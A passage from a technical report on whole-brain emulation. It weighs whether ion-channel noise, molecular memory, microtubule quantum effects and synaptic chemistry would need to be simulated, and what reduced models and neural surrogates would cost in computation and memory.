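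**Noise in the conductance** changes the fraction of whole channels that are open. The best version follows the fraction of channels in each state and is based on 1994 work by Fox and Lu that later modellers largely overlooked. Goldwyn and Shea-Brown found that it closely matched the exact model's fluctuations at rest and during a spike. A version based on measurements at fixed voltages failed during the spike, when the voltage changes quickly. *On stochastic differential equation models for ion channel noise in Hodgkin-Huxley neurons* (2010) reports that following whole channels stays accurate with as few as 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels, the number found in 1 square micrometre of squid membrane.

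Faisal and Laughlin concluded that Langevin approximations break down in axons thinner than 1 micrometre. They meant a simpler kind, whose noise has no memory of earlier activity, so their conclusion may not apply to the better version. But Goldwyn and Shea-Brown tested only a single patch of membrane, and a spike in a thin axon is a harder case. If only two channels are open on average, a Gaussian distribution with the right variance gives a negative number of open channels about 8 percent of the time.

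Approximations have had mixed accuracy in later work. *Diffusion approximation-based simulation of stochastic ion channels* compared several approximations with the exact model in a simulated axon. It found no significant differences in how much spike timing varied, but one method made the spikes too short, which could alter transmitter release. *Channel based generating function approach to the stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley neuronal system* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2016) notes that Langevin methods lose accuracy when there are few channels, and offers a faster alternative with nearly the accuracy of Gillespie's algorithm.

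### What would make single molecules matter

One possible exception is noise that carries information about the past. A small example is the splitting of spikes into early and late groups, which disappeared when Faisal and Laughlin made transitions between closed states deterministic and kept only opening and closing random. They concluded that a population of channels keeps a trace of earlier spikes for many milliseconds, far longer than a single channel usually stays in one state. A model that draws each spike's delay independently would lose this trace.

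Making each delay depend on the last few spikes may fix this. The model would also have to use the same delay for every synapse further along a branch, because they all receive the same late spike. It would need to simulate individual channels only if their arrangement held information that no short list of variables could capture, and if later neurons used that information. Nobody has shown this for axons. An experimenter could look for it by testing whether variation in a neuron's spikes predicts anything about the animal's behaviour after accounting for the neuron's inputs and recent firing.

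The other exception is a rare event with lasting effects, such as an accidental spike that helps to strengthen a synapse or a fluctuation that flips a molecular switch. An emulation must produce such events at roughly the right frequency, but approximations are least reliable for rare events. Suppose again that two channels are open on average. If they open independently, ten or more will be open together about 5 times in 100,000. A Gaussian approximation with the same average and variance gives a probability about 800 times smaller.

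A modeller who checked only averages and variances would miss that error, and ordinary tests of spike timing might miss it too. If the event left a permanent change, the emulation's memories could gradually become ones the original brain was unlikely to have had. Exact simulations of small pieces of membrane could measure in advance how often rare events occur, if the modeller knew which ones to look for.

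## Claims that memory or computation resides in molecules inside the neuron

So far, this report has considered the chemistry inside a neuron only for its effects on voltages and synaptic strengths. Some researchers think that molecules inside the neuron also store memories that are not recorded in synaptic strengths, and a few think that these molecules compute. If they are right, an emulation that reproduced every synapse exactly could still lack some of the original brain's memories.

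The view that memory or computation resides in molecules inside the neuron is a minority position. *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016) reports a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular assemblies of synapses.

### A cell that learns an interval

The best evidence for the minority position comes from a blink reflex. If a tone always precedes a puff of air to the eye by 300 milliseconds, an animal learns to blink at the tone, and the eyelid closes furthest at about the time the puff is due. Purkinje cells in a small zone of the cerebellum control this blink. They normally fire 40 to 80 times per second, which holds the blink back. After training, the tone makes them pause at the right time, and the blink follows.

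The signal from the tone reaches a Purkinje cell through about 200,000 parallel fibres, and the signal from the puff through a single climbing fibre. In the usual explanation, the granule cells that give rise to the parallel fibres respond to the tone with different delays, so which cells are active depends on how much time has passed. Training stores the interval in synaptic strengths by weakening the synapses from the granule cells that are active when the puff arrives, so the Purkinje cell later loses excitation at that moment.

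Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this by bypassing the granule cells. Johansson (2015), in *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, gives the details. The researchers anaesthetised ferrets, removed much of one cerebral hemisphere and cut through the brainstem. The animals could then never wake, so the researchers could stop the anaesthetic, which interferes with the cerebellum. They replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the parallel fibres, usually at 100 identical pulses per second, and the puff with two short bursts of stimulation to the climbing fibres, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first pulse. They repeated this pairing every 15 seconds.

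Before training, the cells either ignored the parallel-fibre pulses or fired more. Afterwards, 23 cells paused at times that matched the trained interval, including four neighbouring cells that the researchers found only after training. The length of the pulse train did not affect the pause. Cells trained on a 200-millisecond interval resumed firing on time even when the pulses continued for 800 milliseconds, and a burst of eight pulses lasting 17.5 milliseconds could trigger the whole pause. When the researchers retrained one cell from 200 to 350 milliseconds, it developed a second pause near the end of the new interval.

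In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the recordings trial by trial, because averages can make a sudden event look gradual. The pause in firing was one unusually long gap between spikes that began abruptly. Its start and end times both scaled with the trained interval but hardly correlated with each other. They infer that the cell reads its stored interval twice, once to stop firing and once to resume.

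Johansson also used drugs to look for the mechanism:

| Blocked target | Its possible role | Effect on the learned pause |
|---|---|---|
| GABA receptors | Inhibition from neighbouring interneurons | Little change |
| AMPA receptors | Ordinary excitation from parallel fibres | Little change |
| mGluR1, a slower glutamate receptor | Timing, in earlier models | Little change |
| Calcium-activated potassium channels | Silencing the cell, in the same models | At most a moderate change |
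| mGluR7, another slow glutamate receptor | Trigger for the pause | Weaker or gone |
| Kir3 potassium channels | Silencing the cell | Much weaker |

The AMPA result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, that the pause comes from weaker excitation through those receptors. Johansson, Carlsson and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Activation of a Temporal Memory in Purkinje Cells by the mGluR7 Receptor* that the pause reflects a separate kind of learning. In the proposed mechanism, glutamate binds to mGluR7, which releases part of a G protein inside the cell. This opens Kir3 channels, potassium flows out and the cell stops firing. More than twenty known proteins regulate how fast G-protein signals start and stop, and Johansson suggests that training selects the ones whose speed matches the interval. This selection is speculation, and nobody has identified what changes in the cell when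 the interval changes.

### Objections to the timing experiments

Electrical pulses travel both ways along a fibre, so the stimulation could have run backwards into the granule cells and restarted the network that the experiment was meant to bypass. Johansson replies that the recordings should then have shown a second spike shortly after each pulse, and that up to 81 identical pulses would have overwhelmed any delicate time code. A 17.5-millisecond burst and an 800-millisecond train also seem unlikely to set off the same pattern in the network.

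Another of his replies, that granule cells show no delayed activity, now looks weaker. Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, imaged granule cells in mice learning when to expect water. Activity in many cells rose until the reward came, at rates that differed between cells, and the rise took longer when the mice learned a longer delay. These delays lasted seconds and the task used a forelimb, so the result doesn't explain the ferret pauses. But it shows that the network can produce the kind of signal the usual explanation requires.

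ten Brinke, Boele and colleagues (2015), in *Evolving Models of Pavlovian Conditioning*, studied awake mice and found that interneuron activity varied with the learned blink. Mice with reduced interneuron input to their Purkinje cells also learned less well. This is compatible with the ferret results, because the GABA blocker tested only whether trained cells need interneurons to produce the pause. Interneurons could still help a normal animal to learn.

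The receptor is a weaker part of the case. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) built a chemical model of the timing in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, and they regard the presence of mGluR7 on Purkinje cells as controversial. If the receptor sits on the parallel fibres instead, blocking it might simply increase glutamate release. Johansson argues that firing should then have risen after the pause as well, and it did not.

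Few laboratories can do these experiments. *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning* (Gornov, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 animal studies and found only three that both manipulated Purkinje cells and measured their activity or structure. It warns that results from the same research group are not fully independent evidence, and calls for direct replication. Rasmussen and Johansson, two of the review's four authors, worked on the original ferret experiments, which makes the warning more credible. The review concludes that the literature supports no single mechanism, and leaves open whether Purkinje cells store the memory, time the response or regulate its expression.

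The experiments are good evidence that a change in parallel-fibre synapses cannot fully explain the pause. They are weaker evidence that a molecule stores the interval, and they provide almost no evidence about memories elsewhere in the brain.

### Gallistel's argument

Gallistel, a cognitive scientist, expects molecular storage for a more general reason. He argues that animals remember quantities such as durations and calculate with them. In conditioning, the number of trials an animal needs depends on the average time between air puffs divided by the time from tone to puff. To compute this ratio, a brain must hold both numbers in a form that arithmetic can use.

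He concludes that a memory must carry information in Claude Shannon's sense. Durations must map one-to-one onto physical traces, forming a code. He thinks a strengthened synapse connects a stimulus to a response but encodes nothing. In the network explanation, an inborn set of cells with different delays does the timing. He compares these cells to "grandmother cells", imaginary neurons that each respond to one particular person. A brain would need one timing cell for every duration it might have to remember.

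He adds that long-term potentiation shares none of the measured properties of conditioning, while the Purkinje pause shares several. For example, neither the pause nor the blink develops at intervals below about 80 to 100 milliseconds, and both return quickly when training resumes after the animal has unlearned them.

The claim that synapses encode nothing seems too strong. Suppose twenty granule cells respond at twenty different delays, and training weakens the synapse of the one that responds at 200 milliseconds. Anyone who knows the delays can identify the trained interval by finding the weak synapse. Because each synapse corresponds to a different interval, the set stores log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, though no single synapse stores that much.

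Gallistel's point about access is harder to answer. The weak synapse makes the cell pause at the right time, but it doesn't give other neurons a number they could divide by another. A molecule inside one Purkinje cell has the same problem, because as far as anyone knows, the cell can signal the number stored in the molecule only by pausing.

*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2023) suggests a compromise in which molecules inside the cell store what the brain has learned about the world and synapses help it draw conclusions from that knowledge. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) still presents competing explanations of where memory is stored.

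Gallistel and colleagues have said that to settle the question for the Purkinje cell, researchers would have to find the molecular change, work out its code, and then make the change artificially and predict the length of the pause. The 2026 review by Gornov and colleagues reports no such result, and recordings from Purkinje cells during conditioning have become rarer since about 2016.

### RNA from trained snails

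The marine snail *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon, a small spout, when something touches it, and holds it in for much longer after electric shocks to its tail. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues gave snails shocks on two consecutive days. The next day, the trained snails kept their siphons in for an average of 56 seconds, compared with about 1 second for untrained snails.

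The researchers then extracted RNA from the snails' nervous systems and injected 70 micrograms into each of fourteen untrained snails. A day later, the seven that had received RNA from trained donors withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the seven that had received RNA from untrained donors. A drug that blocks DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, prevented the effect. In a dish, RNA from trained snails made sensory neurons fire more readily, but not motor neurons.

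*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic view. But the groups were small, and the field has a poor record. In 1966, 23 researchers signed a letter in *Science* saying they could not reproduce the reported transfer of memory between rats.

The RNA may not have transferred a memory. Tomás Ryan, a memory researcher who contributed to *What is memory?*, told the *Guardian* in 2018 that he did not think it had, and that something in the extract was probably hitting a basic switch in the animal. His reading of the behaviour seems right to me, since sensitisation is a general increase in a reflex.

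An injection into the body cavity reaches neurons everywhere, so it can raise the excitability of a whole class of cells. But a memory of a particular place or face seems to require strengthening one chosen synapse without affecting its neighbours, and it is not obvious how an injection could do that.

Earlier work from the same laboratory, which bears more directly on storage, found that a long-term memory could return after treatments had removed both the behaviour and the associated synaptic changes. Trettenbrein (2015), in *Commentary “Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure”*, connects this finding to Gallistel's argument. Ricci, Kim and Johansson (2023), in *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*, cite similar evidence from the mammalian hippocampus. But a memory that outlasts changes in synaptic strength could instead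 be stored in the pattern of connections between neurons, as Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa propose in their part of *What is memory?*, and an emulation would already contain that pattern.

### What a stored number costs

If the molecular view is right, each Purkinje cell contains a molecule that records an interval. As with the CaMKII switch, an emulation could store the value and a rule for writing and reading it, without simulating the molecule.

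Ricci and colleagues have built such a model, using a simple spiking neuron with one voltage and no dendrites. The first pulses of a stimulus start a timer, and the climbing-fibre signal stops it. The model adds the measured interval, with some noise, to a stored histogram of past intervals. At the next stimulus, it converts the histogram into inhibition that is strongest at the times recorded most often. Trained on a 200-millisecond interval, the model cell learned to pause after 124 trials. It also learned two pauses when the interval alternated, and paused correctly after only a brief stimulus. Some of this agreement is built in, because the model discards intervals under 100 milliseconds.

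A timer of this kind might add ten operations per millisecond, or 10^4 FLOP/s per cell. Giving one to each of 86 billion neurons would add about 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of El Capitan's speed. A histogram of 1,000 four-byte numbers per neuron would take about 340 terabytes. Even that is generous. The end of the pause typically varies by 22 percent from trial to trial, and eyeblink conditioning works for intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds. If durations count as different when they are one standard deviation apart, the number a cell can distinguish is

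ln(2/0.1) / 0.22 ≈ 14

which takes less than four bits to store.

Other molecular stores could hold far more. The human genome has about 28 million sites where methylation commonly occurs, or 56 million in a cell with two copies. If every site in every neuron held one bit of memory, an emulation would need about 600,000 terabytes to store them, a hundred times El Capitan's memory and several hundred times as much as one byte for each of 10^15 synapses. But if 1 percent of the sites changed each day, the emulation would need only about 6 × 10^11 updates per second, and most of the data could sit on slower storage until needed.

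Scanning would be the harder problem. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons and their connections, but not which DNA sites carry methyl tags or which regulatory proteins sit beside a channel. A scanner would have to identify these molecules in place, in every neuron. If memories are stored inside individual synapses, as in the model by Mandwal and colleagues, it would have to do so at up to 10^15 locations. Before researchers could replace a molecule with a number, they would also need to know how the molecules encode information, or at least how each molecular state affects the cell.

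### Chemistry that computes

This argument covers molecules that only store information. Molecules that also process it would add operations. Bhalla (2014), in *Molecular computation in neurons*, put the chemical computation in a neuron at about 10^6 steps per second, which works out at 100 per second for each of 10,000 synapses. For a whole brain:

10^6 computations per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^17 computations per second

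El Capitan could perform 18 times as many operations per second as the 10^17 chemical computations. If imitating each chemical computation took 1,000 operations, the total would be 10^20 FLOP/s, and the machine would take about a minute to simulate one second of biological time.

A later paper by Bhalla, *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, describes a possible example of such a computation. In simulations, chemical signals spread along a dendrite and build up most when neighbouring synapses receive inputs in a particular order. Five inputs can arrive in 5! = 120 orders, and a perfect detector would respond to only one. The simulated chemistry is less selective, with the right order often producing about twice as much signal as a scrambled one, and perhaps five times as much at best.

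Bhalla's total of 10^17 FLOP/s is a hundred million times smaller than the 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome because it counts the results of the chemistry rather than the work of simulating every reaction. It is at the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible for matching what a human brain can do, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. So even if neurons do a great deal of chemical computing, existing machines could still be fast enough to emulate a brain, provided someone can work out what the chemistry computes.

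### Quantum states in microtubules

A more radical proposal is that computation happens in microtubules. Tuszynski arrived at 10^28 operations per second by counting the possible states of these protein tubes. *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules* suggests that microtubules help store the intervals that Purkinje cells learn, which would need no unusual physics. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose went much further in the 1990s.

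They proposed that a tubulin dimer, the microtubule's building block, can be in a superposition, meaning a combination of two states at once, and that many dimers become entangled, so that only a joint description of them is complete. Penrose holds that gravity eventually forces a superposition into one state or the other, after a time of about

τ = ħ/E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Larger superpositions collapse sooner. By Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 estimate, about 2 × 10^10 dimers would collapse after 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a common brain rhythm. They identify each collapse with a moment of consciousness.

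Penrose also believes that no algorithm can compute the outcome of these collapses. If he is right, no digital computer could emulate a brain at any speed, and an estimate in FLOP/s would be meaningless. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians can see truths that no formal system can prove. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it.

The main physical objection is decoherence. When a passing ion or water molecule responds differently to the two halves of a superposition, it spreads the difference into the surroundings, and the quantum behaviour is lost for practical purposes. Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, estimated how long this takes when nearby ions cause it:

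τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, m the ion's mass, T the temperature, N the number of elementary charges in superposition, q the elementary charge and s the distance between their two positions. ε₀ is the permittivity of free space and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a microtubule, Tegmark took N to be about 1,000 and s to be 24 nanometres, which gave a decoherence time of about 10^-13 seconds. That is more than a hundred billion times too short for a 25-millisecond computation.

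Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In Hameroff and Penrose's version, the two positions in a superposition differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark used. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They also pointed out that under Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experiments usually find. The theory needs superpositions to last about a thousand times longer than they calculated, and they suggested that ordered water and a gel of actin, another structural protein, could make up the difference by shielding the microtubules.

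The correction to s is fair, since a critic has to test the theory as its supporters hold it. But nobody has shown that the shielding exists in a living neuron. A large superposition also loses coherence faster than a small one. If one dimer stayed coherent for 10^-4 seconds and the surroundings disturbed each dimer independently, a superposition of two joint states of 2 × 10^10 dimers would last only about 5 × 10^-15 seconds.

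### Why entanglement would be expensive

An ordinary model of n two-state parts stores n bits. A complete description of n entangled parts needs 2^n complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each combination of the parts' states. Four rings of a microtubule, with 52 dimers, would need 2^52, or 4.5 × 10^15, amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, these would fill 72,000 terabytes, more than twelve times El Capitan's memory. A medium-sized microtubule with 16,250 dimers would need about 10^4,892 amplitudes, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

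Some entangled systems can be simulated with shortcuts, particularly if each part is entangled with only a few others. No known shortcut works for every quantum computation, which is why people build quantum computers. An emulator with a large enough quantum computer could avoid the exponential cost, unless Penrose is right that the collapses are not computable.

Decoherence removes the problem for an ordinary computer too. If the surroundings keep breaking the entanglement between dimers before it can spread, a program can treat each dimer as changing state at random, and the computation required again grows in proportion to the number of dimers.

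### Light and anaesthetics

Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in the tubulin that makes up microtubules. The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, farther than standard theory predicts, and the anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate reduced this distance. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin dimer, and they did not test whether neurons use the effect.

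Babcock and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, studied superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than they would separately. Their calculations predicted it in microtubules, and they measured an increase in fluorescence efficiency that fits the prediction. This collective quantum effect occurs at ordinary temperatures and takes little computation to simulate. A single excitation shared among n molecules can be described with only n amplitudes, one for each place the excitation could be, and Babcock and colleagues calculated such states for more than 100,000 tryptophans on ordinary computers.

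Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, injected rats with a drug that stabilises microtubules, then gave them the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works, as Hameroff's theory predicts. However, the experiment did not measure any quantum state. Microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could change a neuron's response to an anaesthetic in several ways that don't involve quantum effects.

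### Ordinary quantum chemistry

Every protein depends on quantum mechanics, which determines how electrons form chemical bonds. In some enzymes, a hydrogen nucleus tunnels through an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics. These effects do not make the computation needed to emulate a brain grow exponentially with its size, because the entanglement that matters stays within small groups of atoms.

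In a cell, constant collisions with water and ions keep reaction sites from becoming entangled with one another, so each site can be computed separately and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of sites. For 1,000 sites, each with 20 entangled two-state parts, the calculation needs 1,000 × 2^20, or about 10^9, amplitudes, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. If all 20,000 parts were entangled in an arbitrary way, it would need about 10^6,021 amplitudes.

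Most emulations would not need even the smaller calculation, because the measured reaction rates that particle and voxel models use already include the speed-up from tunnelling.

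## Replacing synaptic chemistry with a few equations

A modeller can use a measured reaction rate instead of simulating the electrons and atoms that produce it. If a smaller set of equations gives the same result, it can replace most of the reactions as well. Dendrite chemistry that responds to the order of its inputs is a good test case because it looks like real computation and one researcher has modelled it both with two variables and inside a detailed neuron.

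### Chemistry that recognises an order

Bhalla (2017), in *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales*, imagined a rat running along a track. As it runs, place cells (neurons that each fire at one location) become active one after another over several seconds. Five of them might connect to a short stretch of dendrite on another neuron, in the same order. The simplest models have two molecules, A and B, which diffuse along the dendrite and react:

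∂A/∂t = D_A ∂²A/∂x² + f(A, B, calcium)

∂B/∂t = D_B ∂²B/∂x² + g(A, B)

The first term in each equation is diffusion, and f and g stand for the reactions. The most selective version works like this:

1. Calcium from the first input activates A, and A then activates more of itself.
2. Active A spreads. At 5 square micrometres per second, it typically moves √(2 × 5 × 2) ≈ 4.5 micrometres in 2 seconds.
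3. If the next input arrives about 3 micrometres away at about that time, its calcium adds to the A already there, and the signal grows.
4. B builds up more slowly and switches A off, so inputs in the wrong order mostly produce weak, short signals.

Bhalla simulated all 120 possible orders of five inputs and calculated

selectivity = (response to the correct order − average response) / largest response

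A value of 0 means that order makes no difference, and a value near 1 means that few other orders produce much response. Of the four sets of reactions he compared, one with only feedback inhibition was not selective, one with feed-forward inhibition was slightly selective, and the two in which A amplifies itself were strongly selective.

He then looked for real chemistry with the same features. A published model of the MAPK pathway, a chain of signalling enzymes, already behaved like a switch, and he added a delayed shut-off. The modified model recognised the correct order, first in a plain cylinder with spines and then in a model neuron with more than 5,700 spines, ion channels, background input and random reactions. The two-variable model had correctly predicted which features the larger model would need, which is better evidence for a reduced model than a good fit made afterwards.

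### What the small model saved and lost

Bhalla gives no running times, but he tested only 12 of the 120 orders in the detailed neuron because it took so much computing. He also skipped the last step, in which MAPK would alter ion channels, and changed the channels by hand. These changes had to be large. Doubling the firing rate, for example, required a tenfold increase in AMPA receptor conductance along 20 micrometres of dendrite.

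The detailed neuron model showed things that the two variables could not. The mechanism worked in the basal branches, but in two other regions it needed spines 20 to 40 percent larger to let in enough calcium. It never worked in the thick main trunk, where the calcium became too dilute. The detailed model was also less fragile. Changing some rates in the small models by 10 percent ruined their selectivity. The full neuron kept at least half of its best selectivity over a roughly twofold range for three of the four parameters tested. A researcher with only the small models might have dismissed the mechanism as too delicate for a living cell.

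An emulation could restore the effect of location by making the calcium signal depend on the size of the spine and the thickness of the branch. The chemistry would still have two variables, so a neuron with 10 millimetres of dendrite, divided into 1-micrometre pieces, would have 20,000 numbers to update. At 100 steps per second and 20 operations per number, that takes 4 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Apart from the cerebellum's granule cells, whose dendrites are short, the brain has about 16 billion neurons, so the total would be about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a third of El Capitan's speed.

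Simple models also make it practical to study larger questions. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* (Somashekar and Bhalla, 2025) used them to test what happens when a neuron receives other inputs at the same time. A single stray input among the five or so synapses reduced selectivity by 65 to 81 percent for sequences of three or four inputs, and by 20 to 30 percent for sequences of six or more. In a simulated network with a faster, calcium-based version of the mechanism, each neuron received about 360 other inputs during the sequence, and selectivity fell from about 0.8 in the dendrite to about 0.06 at the cell body.

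They conclude that chemistry acting over seconds is better suited to changing synaptic strengths than to controlling a neuron's firing from moment to moment. If so, an emulation needs this chemistry mainly for learning. Both papers rest on simulations, so whether real dendrites use the mechanism is still unknown.

### Four steps in place of 120 reactions

Most synaptic chemistry has no two-variable theory to start from, so a modeller has to fit a small model to a large one. Bhalla (2021), in *HillTau*, offers a standard form for doing this. Given an input Y_in and an activator L, the product of each step moves towards a final level

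Y∞ = Y_in Lⁿ / (Kⁿ + Lⁿ)

where K is the activator concentration that gives half the maximum, and n determines how steeply the response rises. Over a time Δt, the product covers part of the remaining distance:

Y(t + Δt) = Y(t) + (Y∞ − Y(t)) × (1 − e^(−Δt/τ))

One such step can replace a chain of reactions, and the slowest reaction usually sets the time constant τ. The program also needs fewer time steps, because for a single reaction the second formula holds over any interval in which the inputs stay constant.

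Bhalla's largest example is a model of how calcium and a growth factor control protein production at a synapse. It has 123 molecules, 120 reactions and more than 360 parameters. A single HillTau step reproduced the steady responses to within about 7 percent but missed some time courses by as much as 42 percent. A four-step version with 10 molecules and 31 parameters reduced the average error to about 9 percent in eight tests that Bhalla had not used for fitting. Across his examples, HillTau ran about 100 times faster than rate equations for small models and more than 1,000 times faster for large ones.

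By his timings, a model with 31 parameters takes about half a microsecond to simulate one biological second, or roughly 500 operations. Running one for each of 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 2 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 20 to 50 million times less than the estimate for the metabolome. Frequent inputs would raise the total, because the program would have to update each synapse more often.

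HillTau leaves out diffusion and randomness, so it could not reproduce the order-detecting dendrite or a spine in which a single channel determines the calcium signal. Bhalla suggests adding a Langevin noise term, an approximation that has had mixed success with ion channels.

HillTau also leaves out the overloading of enzymes, because its reactions do not use up the molecules that drive them. The CaMKII switch simulated by Miller and colleagues has two stable states partly because the enzyme PP1 becomes overloaded and cannot remove every phosphate. A HillTau version would have only one stable state unless the modeller added a feedback step by hand, and a modeller who did not already know about the overload would have no reason to add it.

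### Twelve variables for a lifetime of memories

A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites its old memories, and one that resists change barely records new ones. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, looked for the smallest synapse model that does both jobs well. They describe it as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, potentiation adds liquid to it, and depression removes some. The other beakers stand for hidden chemical processes that slowly exchange liquid with their neighbours:

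C_k du_k/dt = g_(k−1) (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k (u_(k+1) − u_k)

Here u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is the beaker's size and g_k is the width of the tube to the next beaker. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is half as wide, so each level changes four times more slowly than the previous one. Twelve beakers reach a time scale of 2^25 updates, which is 64 years at one update per minute. Reaching the same time scale with identical beakers would take 4,095 of them.

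In both cases the trace of a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t, about as slowly as possible without the strengths growing without limit. Benna and Fusi calculate that for a brain with 10^14 synapses, this could increase memory capacity almost ten-million-fold over earlier models with bounded strengths. The 2005 cascade model was among the best of those earlier models. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes it as one of the first to use hidden states within a synapse to make memories last longer.

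The variables can be stored at low precision. The fastest can have 35 levels and the slowest only two, with almost no loss of performance. Storing all twelve takes about 46 bits per synapse, or 2,300 to 5,800 terabytes for a brain. The upper figure is about all the memory the El Capitan supercomputer has. If updating the twelve variables once takes 100 operations and each synapse is updated 0.1 to 1 times per second, a brain requires between 4 × 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

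The hidden variables also make equally strong synapses respond differently to the same stimulus if their histories differ, which a single number for strength could not do. If a stimulus adds liquid to a later beaker, the strength changes only after a delay. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, synapses with blocked CaMKII strengthened days after stimulation.

But Benna and Fusi designed their synapse to store as many memories as possible, rather than deriving it from measured chemistry. They tested it on random, unrelated memories with an ideal observer who could read every synapse. The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of beakers and tubes, but it loses most of its capacity if potentiation and depression are unbalanced. To use it in an emulation, a brain scan would have to supply twelve starting levels for every synapse, so someone would first have to find out which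 molecules correspond to each beaker.

### Networks trained to imitate a detailed model

A modeller who does not know which equations to write can train a neural network on the inputs and outputs of a detailed model, then use the network, called a surrogate, in place of that model. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained five kinds of network to predict a model neuron's next voltage from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltages and synaptic inputs. Only one kind reproduced spikes. The other four predicted the average voltage once the training data included spikes.

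When the inputs resembled the training data, 84 percent of the spikes that the successful network predicted matched real ones. This fell to 69 percent when the researchers also varied the strength of the inputs. The network predicted about 91 percent of the real spikes in both cases, so its main error on unfamiliar inputs was predicting spikes that did not occur.

*Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* cites earlier work in which surrogates ran up to 100,000 times faster than conventional simulations of networks of up to 5,000 neurons. Training its own surrogate took about a week on four GPUs, but each finished neuron model needs this only once. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends one surrogate to an entire type of neuron.

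Some published speed-ups overstate the surrogate's advantage, though. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) reports a 734-fold gain on a small model of an oscillating chemical reaction, but the surrogate processed many cases at once on a graphics chip, while the ordinary solver processed them one at a time on a standard processor. In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026), a small network replaced the dendrites of a neuron with 154 compartments. The gain was at most 9.5-fold and disappeared when the network was large.

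That hybrid model handled stimuli twice as long as those in its training data. It also gave the right voltages when the researchers put errors into the ion channels, because the network learned to compensate. This is useful for prediction but a problem for emulation, which has to produce the right output through the right mechanisms. A close match in voltage would not show that the channels were correct.

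Surrogates can fail badly outside their training data. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a surrogate from outside neuroscience that was trained on a narrow range of conditions. In all five training runs, it broke down in a region absent from its training data. Training on the full range made the simulation fail sooner, typically after 21 steps instead of 75. *Hybrid Neural World Models* includes a warning signal for unreliable predictions, but in one test far from the training data the signal did worse than chance. An emulated brain would eventually face illnesses, drugs and decades of ageing, and a training set is unlikely to cover them all.

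An ordinary surrogate gives one answer for each input, so modelling randomness requires a different kind. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) reproduces the spread of a neuron's responses, including at currents absent from training, but runs more slowly than surrogates without randomness. For chemistry, *Data-driven Effective Modeling of Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* (2026) trains a network to draw the state of a reaction system after a fixed interval, instead of simulating each reaction event as Gillespie's algorithm does. *Interpretable Neural Approximation of Stochastic Reaction Dynamics with Guaranteed Reliability* (2025) combines a trained network with exact simulations, so the result does not depend on the network alone. It estimates averages and probabilities, which a modeller needs to fill in a table for a reduced synapse.

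### Carlsmith's budget

Carlsmith did not start from any particular synapse model. He estimated how many operations a computer would need each time a spike reaches a synapse:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One operation is enough to add a stored weight to the receiving neuron's input. A hundred leaves room for a more complicated response.

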